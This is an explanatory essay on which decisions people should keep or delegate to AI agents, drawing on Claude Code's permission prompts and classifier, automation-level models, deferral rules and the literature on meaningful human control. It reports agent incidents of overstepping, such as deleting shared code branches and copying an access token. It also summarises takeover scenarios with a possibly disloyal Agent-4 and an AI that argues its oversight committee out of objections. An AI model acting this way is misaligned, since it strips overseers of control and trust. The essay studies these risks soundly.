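# Which decisions humans should keep and which to delegate to AI in order to stay in control

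## Why people must choose which decisions to keep

People increasingly use AI systems as agents, which work through the steps of a task on their own once a person assigns it. Most steps involve a decision, so someone has to choose which decisions a human will make and which the AI will make alone. This choice comes up in hospitals, armies and governments, and in everyday use with coding agents, which read, write and run software on a user's computer.

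Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally waited for the user to press "approve" before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. A person reading each command before it ran could have stopped all of these.

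The difficulty is that the prompts require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes half a minute to read properly, reviewing them takes an hour and forty minutes. With four such agents, it takes nearly seven hours. The number of requests grows with the number and speed of the agents, but a person's review capacity, the number of decisions that person can examine properly in a given time, stays about the same.

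Users cope with permission prompts by approving almost all of them, 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a second AI model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

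The company ran this study itself, on a feature it was about to make standard, and the testers worked in an artificial project with none of their own files at risk. Developers might read more carefully when their own work is at risk. Still, the fall during a session suggests that repeated requests for approval make people less attentive. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of the rejected plans will have been matters of taste rather than dangers, but the rejections show people exercising a preference, while the 3% rate for commands is little evidence of that.

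In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. The agent now reads files and edits the project without asking, and the classifier checks riskier actions, such as mass deletions or sending data outside the company. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Escalation means passing a decision from an AI to a human because it meets some test of importance or doubt. Users also decide for themselves what to check. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent run without asking for all coding work but checks each item when the agent reviews other teams' code on the engineer's behalf. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), people at AI companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. At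 these companies, the choice of which decisions to keep also covers the research that produces the next AI systems.

### The parts of delegation

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to decide how to do it. This authority distinguishes delegation from dividing up work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns responsibility, so somebody has to answer for the outcome.

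A person can delegate some parts of a decision and keep others. Take an agent at work on an online shop:

- Setting the goal: deciding that the faulty checkout page matters more today than the slow search page.
- Choosing the means: patching the old payment code or replacing it.
- Carrying out: writing the code and running it.
- Reviewing: checking that the change works and breaks nothing else.
- Authorising: allowing the change to go live for customers.

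The economists Fama and Jensen made a similar division in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) to explain how large companies survive even though their managers bear little of the financial result. They split a decision into initiation (producing proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring. They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesized that such companies survive because different people handle the management and control of the same decision. Managers propose decisions and carry them out, while a board approves and monitors them.

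Permission prompts follow this pattern, with the agent as manager and the user as board. The pattern depends on whoever ratifies a proposal being able to judge it. Fama and Jensen noted that in a complex organisation the knowledge needed for control is itself scattered among many people, so control has to be delegated downwards too. In Claude Code, for example, an AI classifier took over part of the control because users had stopped reading the prompts.

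Reviewing and authorising can also happen separately. A reviewer may find a fault but have no power to stop the release, and a manager may sign a release without looking at it. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without forming one's own judgement of it.

### Approval, veto and audit

Three terms for the human's role while a machine acts became common in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines them. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and a weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input.

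A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can veto it. If the person doesn't respond, an action that needs approval is blocked, but one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. Another option is audit, in which somebody examines the record afterwards. An auditor can read a sample, so the work need not grow with every action, and the findings can lead to repairs or stricter rules. But audit comes too late for irreversible actions. Tomašev and colleagues cite executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation as examples, and argue that such tasks need stricter limits than drafting an email does.

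The labels describe the formal arrangement, and people may have less control in practice. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if supervision was so limited that it was effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon. It also cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but held that an override would be ineffective if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement.

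### Machines that act faster than people can intervene

A veto works only if someone notices the problem and acts before the machine has finished. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that building a machine does not guarantee that people can intervene in what it does. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but not necessarily in the time the machine takes to act. Their criticism may then arrive long after it could have helped, just as a driver may see a wall and brake only after the car has hit it.

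Wiener's evidence, modest by present standards, was that programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that a switch to stop the machine is not enough, because the operator must also know when to use it. He compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the brain gets no feedback about the body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

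Wiener saw two solutions. The first was for human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. If it couldn't, people should make sure, before starting a machine they cannot interrupt, that its goal is the one they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". In the present debate, people use the first idea to argue for delegating less and the second to argue for building AI that deserves trust.

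By 2017, the Future of Life Institute had published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, including one on human control: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several researchers what this principle required. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene was unsure what would violate it, since people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate to them every decision they make. He took it to mean that people should knowingly decide which decisions the machine makes. For example, a person controlling a walking robot doesn't choose where each foot lands, but someone has decided to leave that to the robot.

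Greene thought it much harder to limit what is delegated to a system that behaves flexibly. An employer who tells a worker to solve a problem does not add that the worker must not murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it, because the worker already knows. A machine may not share such assumptions, so Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that people had already given up control in fields such as stock trading, where events move too fast for them. Yampolskiy was content with this as long as the machines decide as people would with enough time and data. People would want to step in only where the machines would decide differently, and nobody knows how to find those cases reliably.

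### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Greene's reading implies that people can also hand decisions over without choosing to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust handoff, AI systems gain the ability to do grave harm, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them.

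Kokotajlo gives a small and a large example of a trust handoff. In the small one, a programmer has Claude Code write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes without being noticed. The large one takes place in September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. Thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 run in a fictional company's data centres, help secure the company's network, and design their own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it may end up controlling the whole world.

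A small example of decision handoff is a programmer who states a goal and then accepts every AI suggestion unless it looks absurd within two seconds. A larger example is set in July 2028, when an American superintelligence that must obey an Oversight Committee negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee approves the treaty. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the members came to agree.

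The draft compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. Nobody overrules the king, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind, not the king's. In economists' terms, the king has formal authority, the right to decide, and the vizier has real authority, the effective control over what is decided. Wiener had used a similar picture of a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master.

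Either handoff, of trust or of decisions, can happen without the other, though Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine AI systems that make all the important decisions but are guarded well enough that they could do no great harm. It is easier to imagine people handing off trust but keeping the decisions. A nonprofit's board may be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or defy an order, yet decline to hire that person because of a different attitude to risk. Similarly, people might trust an AI not to betray them but still not want it to set policy. In the draft, Kokotajlo guesses that those in charge of powerful AI will hand off trust too early, while the danger is high, and decisions too late, keeping humans in the loop after they have become mostly a hindrance.

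In the comments on the draft, a LessWrong user named Onni objected that both terms are vague. The draft raises the hope that AIs monitoring one another might let humanity avoid trust handoff, but it also lists a system of mutually monitoring AIs as one form of trust handoff. Human society fits the definition too. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet few people would say that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. A speaker can defend the weak claim that AIs running an economy could take over if they all conspired, then move to the strong claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable. And because no line separates handoff from its absence, nobody can show that a prediction of handoff by a certain date was wrong. Onni preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how far power is concentrated in a single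 AI.

Kokotajlo denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable, agreed that they should be easier to measure, and asked for better terms. A later wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes handoff along several dimensions, including the scope of the decisions and how easily people could take them back. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, thinks the chance that decisions will return to humans is high enough that societies should not dismantle their human institutions in the meantime.

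The objection seriously weakens the idea that handoff happens on a specific date, more so for trust handoff than for decision handoff. The vizier comparison at least offers a way to test for handoff, by measuring how often the human's opinion changes the outcome. By that measure, Claude Code's users have largely handed off single commands but kept control of plans. The test is imperfect because it can't distinguish a user who agrees with every proposal after careful thought from one who approves them all without reading.

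### Five views and three questions

Writers on the subject give five main answers to the question of which decisions people should keep:

- Each task should go to whichever does it better, the human or the machine.
- Some decisions should be reserved, meaning that only a human may authorise them, however capable the AI becomes.
- People should delegate most things and concentrate their attention on a critical core, the small set of decisions where a mistake would matter most.
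- People should delegate less than they do, because they cannot follow what they have delegated and so lose control of more than they meant to give away.
- People should hand nearly all decisions to AI once it has earned their trust, a condition that Redwood Research, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), calls full deference.

Much of the disagreement between them is about facts. One question is whether anyone can recognise the critical decisions in advance, since reserving them for people gives little protection if a disaster starts with a choice that looked routine. Another is whether people who approve an AI's proposal judge it for themselves. If they do not, the AI is in effect making the decisions reserved for people. A third is whether organisations under competition keep the decisions they reserve when a rival can move faster by dropping the human step.

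## The view that each task should go to whoever does it better

Long before AI agents existed, engineers had to decide which of a system's functions, such as watching a radar screen or computing a flight path, to give to its human operators and which to its machines. They call this function allocation. The simplest method is to give each function to whichever performs it better. Under this method, people keep a decision only as long as they make it better than a machine would.

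### Fitts's list

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) listed what people and machines each did better at the time. Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, wrote it with nine colleagues for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of American air traffic control.

According to the list, people were better than machines at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of memories, reasoning inductively (drawing a general principle from many observations) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, which includes calculation, and doing many things at once. Some of these claims were based on measurements.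 In one experiment, disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft after seeing their instruments, much longer than an autopilot would need. For other claims, the psychologists admitted they had little more than informed opinion.

Fitts and the others also concluded that people make poor monitors. If machines do the work while people watch for faults, they grow bored and inattentive. They also can't decide sensibly in an emergency unless they have followed the air traffic up to that moment. The group wanted machines to monitor people instead, using equipment that would stop anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that presented the report, expected readers to dispute this and wrote in the foreword that research could settle it.

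The psychologists qualified the whole list by noting that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build. Much of the human column is now open to dispute. For example, machine learning is inductive reasoning by machine, and software now recognises many patterns better than people do. Fitts gave a deeper reason to expect this in 1962, when he argued that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function well enough to describe it mathematically, engineers should be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. With machine learning, engineers don't need even that understanding, because they can train a system on examples of a skill that nobody can describe.

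### Levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each function wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles that search for and recover objects under water while a person controls them from a distance. Person and computer share this work in varying proportions, and the two engineers described ten levels of sharing. Later writers usually summarise the scale as follows:

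1. The human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
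9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

At level 5 the human must approve an action before it happens, and at level 6 the human can veto it. From level 7 the human can no longer stop an action beforehand, and from level 8 the human may not learn of it. Claude Code's permission prompts were at level 5, and ordinary file edits in its new default mode are at roughly level 7.

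A single level of automation is too coarse a description for a system that does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A hospital might use a high level of automation to collect every patient's readings and work out who is deteriorating. The same software might only suggest a treatment, and a nurse would give the injection by hand.

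A designer also needs a way to choose among the ten levels of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each arrangement mainly by how it affects the performance of the people in it, because automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine. Their secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions.

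### Automation changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002) drew a more radical conclusion from the same observation. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, they rejected lists like Fitts's altogether. "MABA-MABA" is a common nickname for such lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists are based on the idea of substitution, in which a machine takes over one task and the human's other tasks stay the same. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together, rather than who does what.

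Coding agents illustrate the objection. A programmer who writes the payment code for an online shop knows why each line is there. If an agent writes it, the programmer has to read unfamiliar code and judge whether it is safe. Reviewing code is a different job from writing it, so comparing how well the programmer and the agent write code doesn't measure how well the programmer will review the agent's work.

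The objection refutes any comparison that assumes the human's job will stay the same. But somebody must still decide what to delegate, including whether the agent may release the code without asking. A designer can partly answer the objection by counting the new work as a drawback of delegating.

### The deferral rule

Machine learning researchers have formalized the comparison as "learning to defer", a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing. The aim is a system that either answers a case or passes it to a human expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that determines whether the classifier or the expert should give it, which in effect automates escalation. The method needs only samples of the expert's decisions,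 not an account of how the expert reaches them.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out how researchers score such a system. A wrong answer from the system costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Passing the case on costs a fixed amount β for consulting the expert, plus a further amount α if the expert turns out to be wrong. On average, then, the system does best to answer for itself when:

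P(system wrong) < α × P(expert wrong) + β

Researchers can't easily train a system directly on this score, because it jumps between fixed values and gives training no slope to follow. They use a smoother substitute instead, and much of the research is about which substitutes lead to the right division of cases. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, some earlier substitutes lack a guarantee called realizable H-consistency, which roughly means that training will find a perfect division of the cases if the system can represent one. Without this guarantee, a system may keep cases that the expert would have handled better.

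Someone who delegates whole tasks also has to pay for checking the AI's work. With that cost included, the rule is to delegate when:

(AI's error rate × cost of an error) + cost of checking < (human's error rate × cost of an error) + cost of the human's time

Two tasks at an online shop, with invented numbers, illustrate the comparison. The AI's error rate counts only the mistakes that get past the checking. The first task is sorting customers' messages by department, where each missorted message costs the shop £4 in delay. An employee's time costs 50p per message, and the employee missorts 3% of them, which adds an expected 12p, for a total of 62p. An AI missorts 5%, which costs 20p per message, and spot checks add 5p, for a total of 25p. The shop should delegate the sorting, even though the AI makes more mistakes.

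The other task is deciding whether a change to the payment code may go live. A bad change costs the shop £20,000. An engineer gets 1% of these decisions wrong, an expected loss of £200, and spends £100 of time on each, for a total of £300 per decision. The AI gets 3% wrong, an expected loss of £600, and checking its reasoning costs another £40, for a total of £640. The engineer should keep the decision because the expected total is lower.

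Suppose the AI improves. At an error rate of 1.3%, its expected cost is £260 plus £40, the same as the engineer's. Below that rate the shop should delegate, so the AI takes over while it is still wrong more often than the engineer.

In practice some changes are harder than others, and a system that learns to defer can divide them between the AI and the engineer. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes a year, and the AI's error rate rises evenly from zero on the easiest to some maximum on the hardest. The engineer's error rate is 1% at every level of difficulty, and the costs stay the same.

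| AI's error rate on the hardest change | Changes the AI decides | Changes the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 870 |
| 5% | 260 | 740 |
| 2% | 650 | 350 |
| 1.3% or less | 1,000 | 0 |

The engineer is as skilled in the last row as in the first. Higher stakes wouldn't keep the task with the engineer either. If a bad change cost £2 million instead of £20,000, the AI would take over once its error rate fell to about 1.003%. The cost of the engineer's time would then hardly matter, so under the rule the AI would only need to be about as accurate as the engineer.

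A defender of human involvement can reply that people and AI fail on different cases. The engineer may know from a phone call that the payment provider is about to change its systems, and the AI may not. As long as such cases exist, the share of tasks that go to humans will stop shrinking before it reaches zero. But the shop could give the AI a record of the call, and has a financial reason to do so.

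Another reply is that the engineer and the AI could make every decision together and do better than either alone, but the evidence for this is mixed. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. Working together improved the result by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better. The combination did worse on decision-making tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something.

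These results support the skill view more strongly than any list of abilities, because they suggest that when the AI is better at a decision, keeping a person involved makes the outcome worse. But the results are averages, which may not reveal rare disasters. For this reason, Afroogh and colleagues think it may be worth involving people in high-risk work even where the AI performs better on average.

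### Which features of a task matter

The deferral rule requires estimates of error rates and costs, which a manager assigning a new task seldom has. A February 2026 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead offers a checklist of eleven task characteristics that bear on whether and how to delegate. The table applies the checklist to two jobs at the online shop: speeding up the search page and writing to customers whose data was stolen.

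| Characteristic | Speeding up the search page | Writing to customers about stolen data |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: how difficult the task is | Moderate | Moderate |
| Criticality: how much harm a failure does | Low; the page stays slow | High; lawsuits and lost customers |
| Uncertainty: how unclear the situation is | Low | High; the investigation is still going on |
| Duration: how long it takes | An afternoon | Several days |
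| Cost: money and computing | Small | Small |
| Resource requirements: tools, data and permissions | A test copy of the site | Customer records and legal advice |
| Constraints: legal, ethical and practical limits | Few | Laws on reporting data theft |
| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | High; a timer and automated tests | Low; no test for the right degree of candour |
| Reversibility: how far someone can undo the effects | High; restore the old code | None after the emails go out |
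| Contextuality: how much sensitive background it needs | Little | A great deal |
| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of preference | Low | High |

The two jobs are about equally complex, so someone comparing only skill might treat them alike. They differ most in criticality, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity. The first three fit into the deferral rule: criticality makes an error more harmful, reversibility makes it less harmful, and verifiability makes the work easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues write that highly verifiable work, such as a mathematical proof, allows "trustless" delegation, in which nobody needs to trust whoever did the work. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

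The rule works less well for subjective tasks. Nobody can measure an AI's error rate at writing a letter until someone has decided what makes a letter good. For such tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want a human to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback.

They also propose that an agent should receive a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until someone can check each one with an available method. For the letter, an agent could compile the list of affected customers, which an engineer can compare with the server logs. It could also check that the letter contains every item the law requires. The shop's managers would have to decide how much blame to accept and what compensation to offer, because splitting those choices further doesn't make them any easier to verify.

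Delegation itself also takes work. Tomašev and colleagues would let short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the delegation procedure, because the overhead would exceed the tasks' value. An AI doing high-consequence work may need so much monitoring that delegating to a human would take fewer resources.

Afroogh and colleagues cite hospital research by Dai and Singh which, unlike some other studies, found that the case for using AI does not change steadily with risk. AI was best used to screen low-risk patients first, and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients after a specialist. For patients in between, whose condition was the most uncertain, doctors sometimes did best without AI.

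Tomašev and colleagues also take the idea of span of control from human organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, it means the number of agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with few missed errors. The paper gives no general figure, because the number depends on the goal and the field, and critical tasks justify closer and more expensive oversight. For example, an engineer with four hours a day for oversight could supervise 24 agents if their work passes through automated tests and each needs ten minutes of attention, but only four if the agents write to customers and each needs an hour.

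This also affects the deferral rule, because the £100 for the engineer's time assumed that the engineer had time to give. When more agents need some of the same four hours, time spent on one decision leaves less for the others, so the cost of keeping a decision rises above £100. Under the rule, the shop would then delegate more decisions even if the AI did not improve.

The checklist doesn't weight its items, so two managers could fill in the table the same way and still disagree about whether an agent should write the letter. Tomašev and colleagues leave that choice to whoever is delegating the task.

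### What people want to delegate

One way to find the missing weights is to ask people. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, assembled 100 tasks from academic papers, popular portrayals of AI and everyday life, and asked people how much of each task they would want an AI to do. They also examined four factors that might explain the answers: the person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. Respondents seldom wanted the AI to have full control, and strongly preferred that a person lead and the machine assist. Of these factors, trust correlated most closely with their preferences.

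The survey predates the general use of chatbots and coding agents, so most respondents were judging machines they had never used. It is better evidence of attitudes in 2019 than of what people would delegate to AI today. In 2023, He and colleagues asked a similar question. According to Afroogh and colleagues, they found that workers' willingness to automate a task depended on how serious they thought a failure would be, whether they felt AI threatened to displace people, and how familiar and complex the task was. Workers were comfortable with fully automating some tasks where any mistake would be small and easy to fix.

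People can delegate more in practice than they tell researchers they want to. Claude Code's users often switch off its permission checks, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to lead. This doesn't refute the survey, because coding is only one kind of task and these users chose to use an agent. But if people's preferences depend on how much they trust AI, as Lubars and Tan's correlation suggests, they will want to delegate more as it becomes more reliable. The limits that the surveys place on the skill view would then be temporary.

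### Authority as a motive for effort

The comparison so far has treated the human's error rate as fixed, but the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled what happens if it depends on who holds authority. According to an account of their work by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, employees work harder to gather information when the decision is theirs. A firm may therefore benefit from leaving a decision with an employee even if the AI would decide better, because the authority keeps the employee paying attention.

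The model also implies that a better AI can leave a firm worse off. Suppose an AI judges 80% of loan applications correctly, and an alert loan officer catches half of its mistakes. Together they get 90% right. The bank then buys an AI that gets 88% right. The officer now finds so few mistakes that checking hardly seems worth the effort, so the officer stops. The bank's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

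Athey, Bryan and Gans distinguish four kinds of AI by who decides and how the human responds. Replacement AI is good enough to decide alone, but the data to train it may be too expensive. Unreliable AI also makes the decisions, and works best if it errs often enough to keep the people working with it alert. Augmentation AI gives good advice to a person who still decides and still has a reason to make an effort. Antagonistic AI is designed to propose outcomes that the person dislikes, so that the person has to work to overrule it.

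Hiring shows how antagonistic AI would work. A manager who prefers applicants of a similar background can put in less effort if the AI has learned the same preference. If the AI is unbiased, the manager has to read all the applications to argue for a favourite. That extra effort doesn't help a firm that wanted unbiased hiring. But if the firm lets the AI overrule the manager, the manager loses the motivation to put in the effort.

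The model is theoretical, so it shows that such effects are possible but not how large they are. Giving people authority also doesn't always make them put in effort. The paid testers in Anthropic's study could have refused any command, but they let most of the dangerous ones through. Still, the model gives a performance-based reason to let people keep some decisions that an AI would make better.

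### Once the AI is better

Even that reason holds only while the AI has enough faults for human effort to make up for. If the bank's next AI gets 95% of applications right on its own, the bank does better with an idle loan officer than it did with an alert one and the earlier AI. The skill view assigns decisions based on performance, so it gives people no reason to keep a decision once the AI is better at it, after counting the costs of checking and of people's time. Under this view, the same is true of every kind of decision, including how much power to give the AI itself.

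Following this view also means judging each task separately. A company might hand over its payment approvals to AI, then its hiring, then its budget, and gain each time. It may end up with nobody able to take these decisions back, partly because people lose skills they no longer use. The company can't see this loss by considering any one delegation alone, because it results from all of them together.

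A defender of the skill view could put a price on human control and add it to the cost of delegating. People already value some activities because of who does them. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children for the closeness, even though an AI could do it. If the shop valued human control over its payment code at £200 per change, it would delegate only if the AI's expected cost were below £100. At £300 or more, it wouldn't delegate even to an AI that never made a mistake. The decision therefore depends on the value the shop chooses, which it can't work out by comparing error rates.

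## The view that some decisions must stay human whatever the machine's skill

The managers of the online shop could justify keeping a person in charge of the payment code only by assigning a value to human control. Some writers refuse to do this. They hold that people should keep certain decisions even if AI becomes better at making them. On this view, a society, a company or a person should have a list of decisions reserved for humans, but these writers disagree about how to draw it up.

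### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum knew how simple the program was, and Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes him on his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) recounts that admirers hailed ELIZA as the basis for an efficient electronic psychotherapy that could reach many more patients.

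Weizenbaum replied with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary, deciding is a computation that somebody can eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in emotions and other things nobody can calculate. For example, a computer could decide which prison sentence best matches those in similar past cases, but a judge choosing the sentence may also feel that the defendant deserves mercy.

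In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum granted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions as judges or psychiatrists, but held that they would "always and necessarily" do so on grounds that people ought to reject. He based the limits on what computers ought to do rather than what they can do, so pointing to a more accurate machine doesn't answer his objection. The same passage ends with a milder claim, that people ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody now knows how to make computers wise. Only this second prohibition would lapse if somebody built a wise computer.

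Angus admired Weizenbaum's book but complained that it never explains what judgement is, beyond saying that it isn't calculation. Without a fuller explanation, it is hard to tell which decisions need judgement. The philosopher James Moor attacked Weizenbaum's argument that computers are outsiders to human life, whose reasons could never suit human affairs. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) answered that outsiders can be competent even though they often lack information. A visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. If a computer justified its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, people could assess those reasons as they would a human judge's.

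Moor's reply refutes the "always and necessarily" part of the claim, because nobody has shown that a machine's reasons must be unacceptable. But his test has become harder to apply. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could list which of its 200 or so rules it had used to reach a conclusion. A modern language model, by contrast, can write a persuasive justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

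### Facts and judgements

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) separates decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so patients should want the most accurate answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. He expects such tasks to follow the pattern of chess, where the best player was first a human, then a human working with a computer, and finally a computer alone. The right immigration policy is a question of judgement, because it depends on what a society values and has no single correct answer. Once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

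Most decisions contain both kinds of question. Malik (2020), in *artificial intelligence and human judgment*, discusses the reopening of schools during the Covid pandemic. Ministers said they were following the science, but even perfect knowledge of how children catch and spread the virus would not have settled whether to reopen, because ministers also had to weigh illness against lost schooling. A reader of Schneier's essay suggested that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a society might still find those deaths less acceptable. Even diagnosing a tumour leads to a judgement, since an 85-year-old patient may not want the operation that the diagnosis would normally call for. Schneier's line therefore works better when drawn within decisions than between them. For example, a hospital can delegate the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the patient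 and doctor.

It also takes a further argument to show that a human must answer questions of judgement. Moor used a similar distinction without drawing that conclusion. Betting on a horse has a clear standard of success, so a long record of wins is enough to prove competence. The standard for choosing a career is fuzzy, so an observer has to look at the reasons as well as the record. Recommending drugs also has a fuzzy standard, because experts disagree about some cases. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found the program MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 75% of the time. Moor thought a fuzzy standard makes a computer's competence harder to establish but doesn't rule it out.

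Sending hard cases back to people also takes time. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers choices between options that have no common scale of value, and observes that a self-driving car that returned every such choice to the driver would be dangerous and defeat its own purpose. In such cases people can keep the judgement only by making it earlier, as a policy the car follows.

### Tracking and tracing

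People who set a policy in advance need some assurance that the machine will follow it for the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define that assurance in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and many governments had endorsed it without agreeing on its meaning. The two philosophers argue that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee control, because an operator may press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, without knowing what the button will do. They propose two conditions instead, both of which a system must meet.

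Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes with the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Suppose a commander will not attack a target if children are there. The weapon must detect children when they are present, not report them when they are absent, and hold fire when it detects them. A good record isn't enough to show tracking, which also depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. The philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a weapon that had learned to recognise children by their school uniforms might pass every test on a weekday but kill children on a Sunday because they were wearing other clothes.

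Tracing means that people can follow any outcome back to at least one human who understood the system and its moral significance. Drunk drivers are to blame for crashes they were too drunk to prevent, because they chose to drink. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that steers the plane in split-second emergencies, and the pilot can override it in some circumstances. A pilot who never checks how it works and then cannot prevent a collision may be responsible because they didn't check. If the designers made checking impossible, or misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to them.

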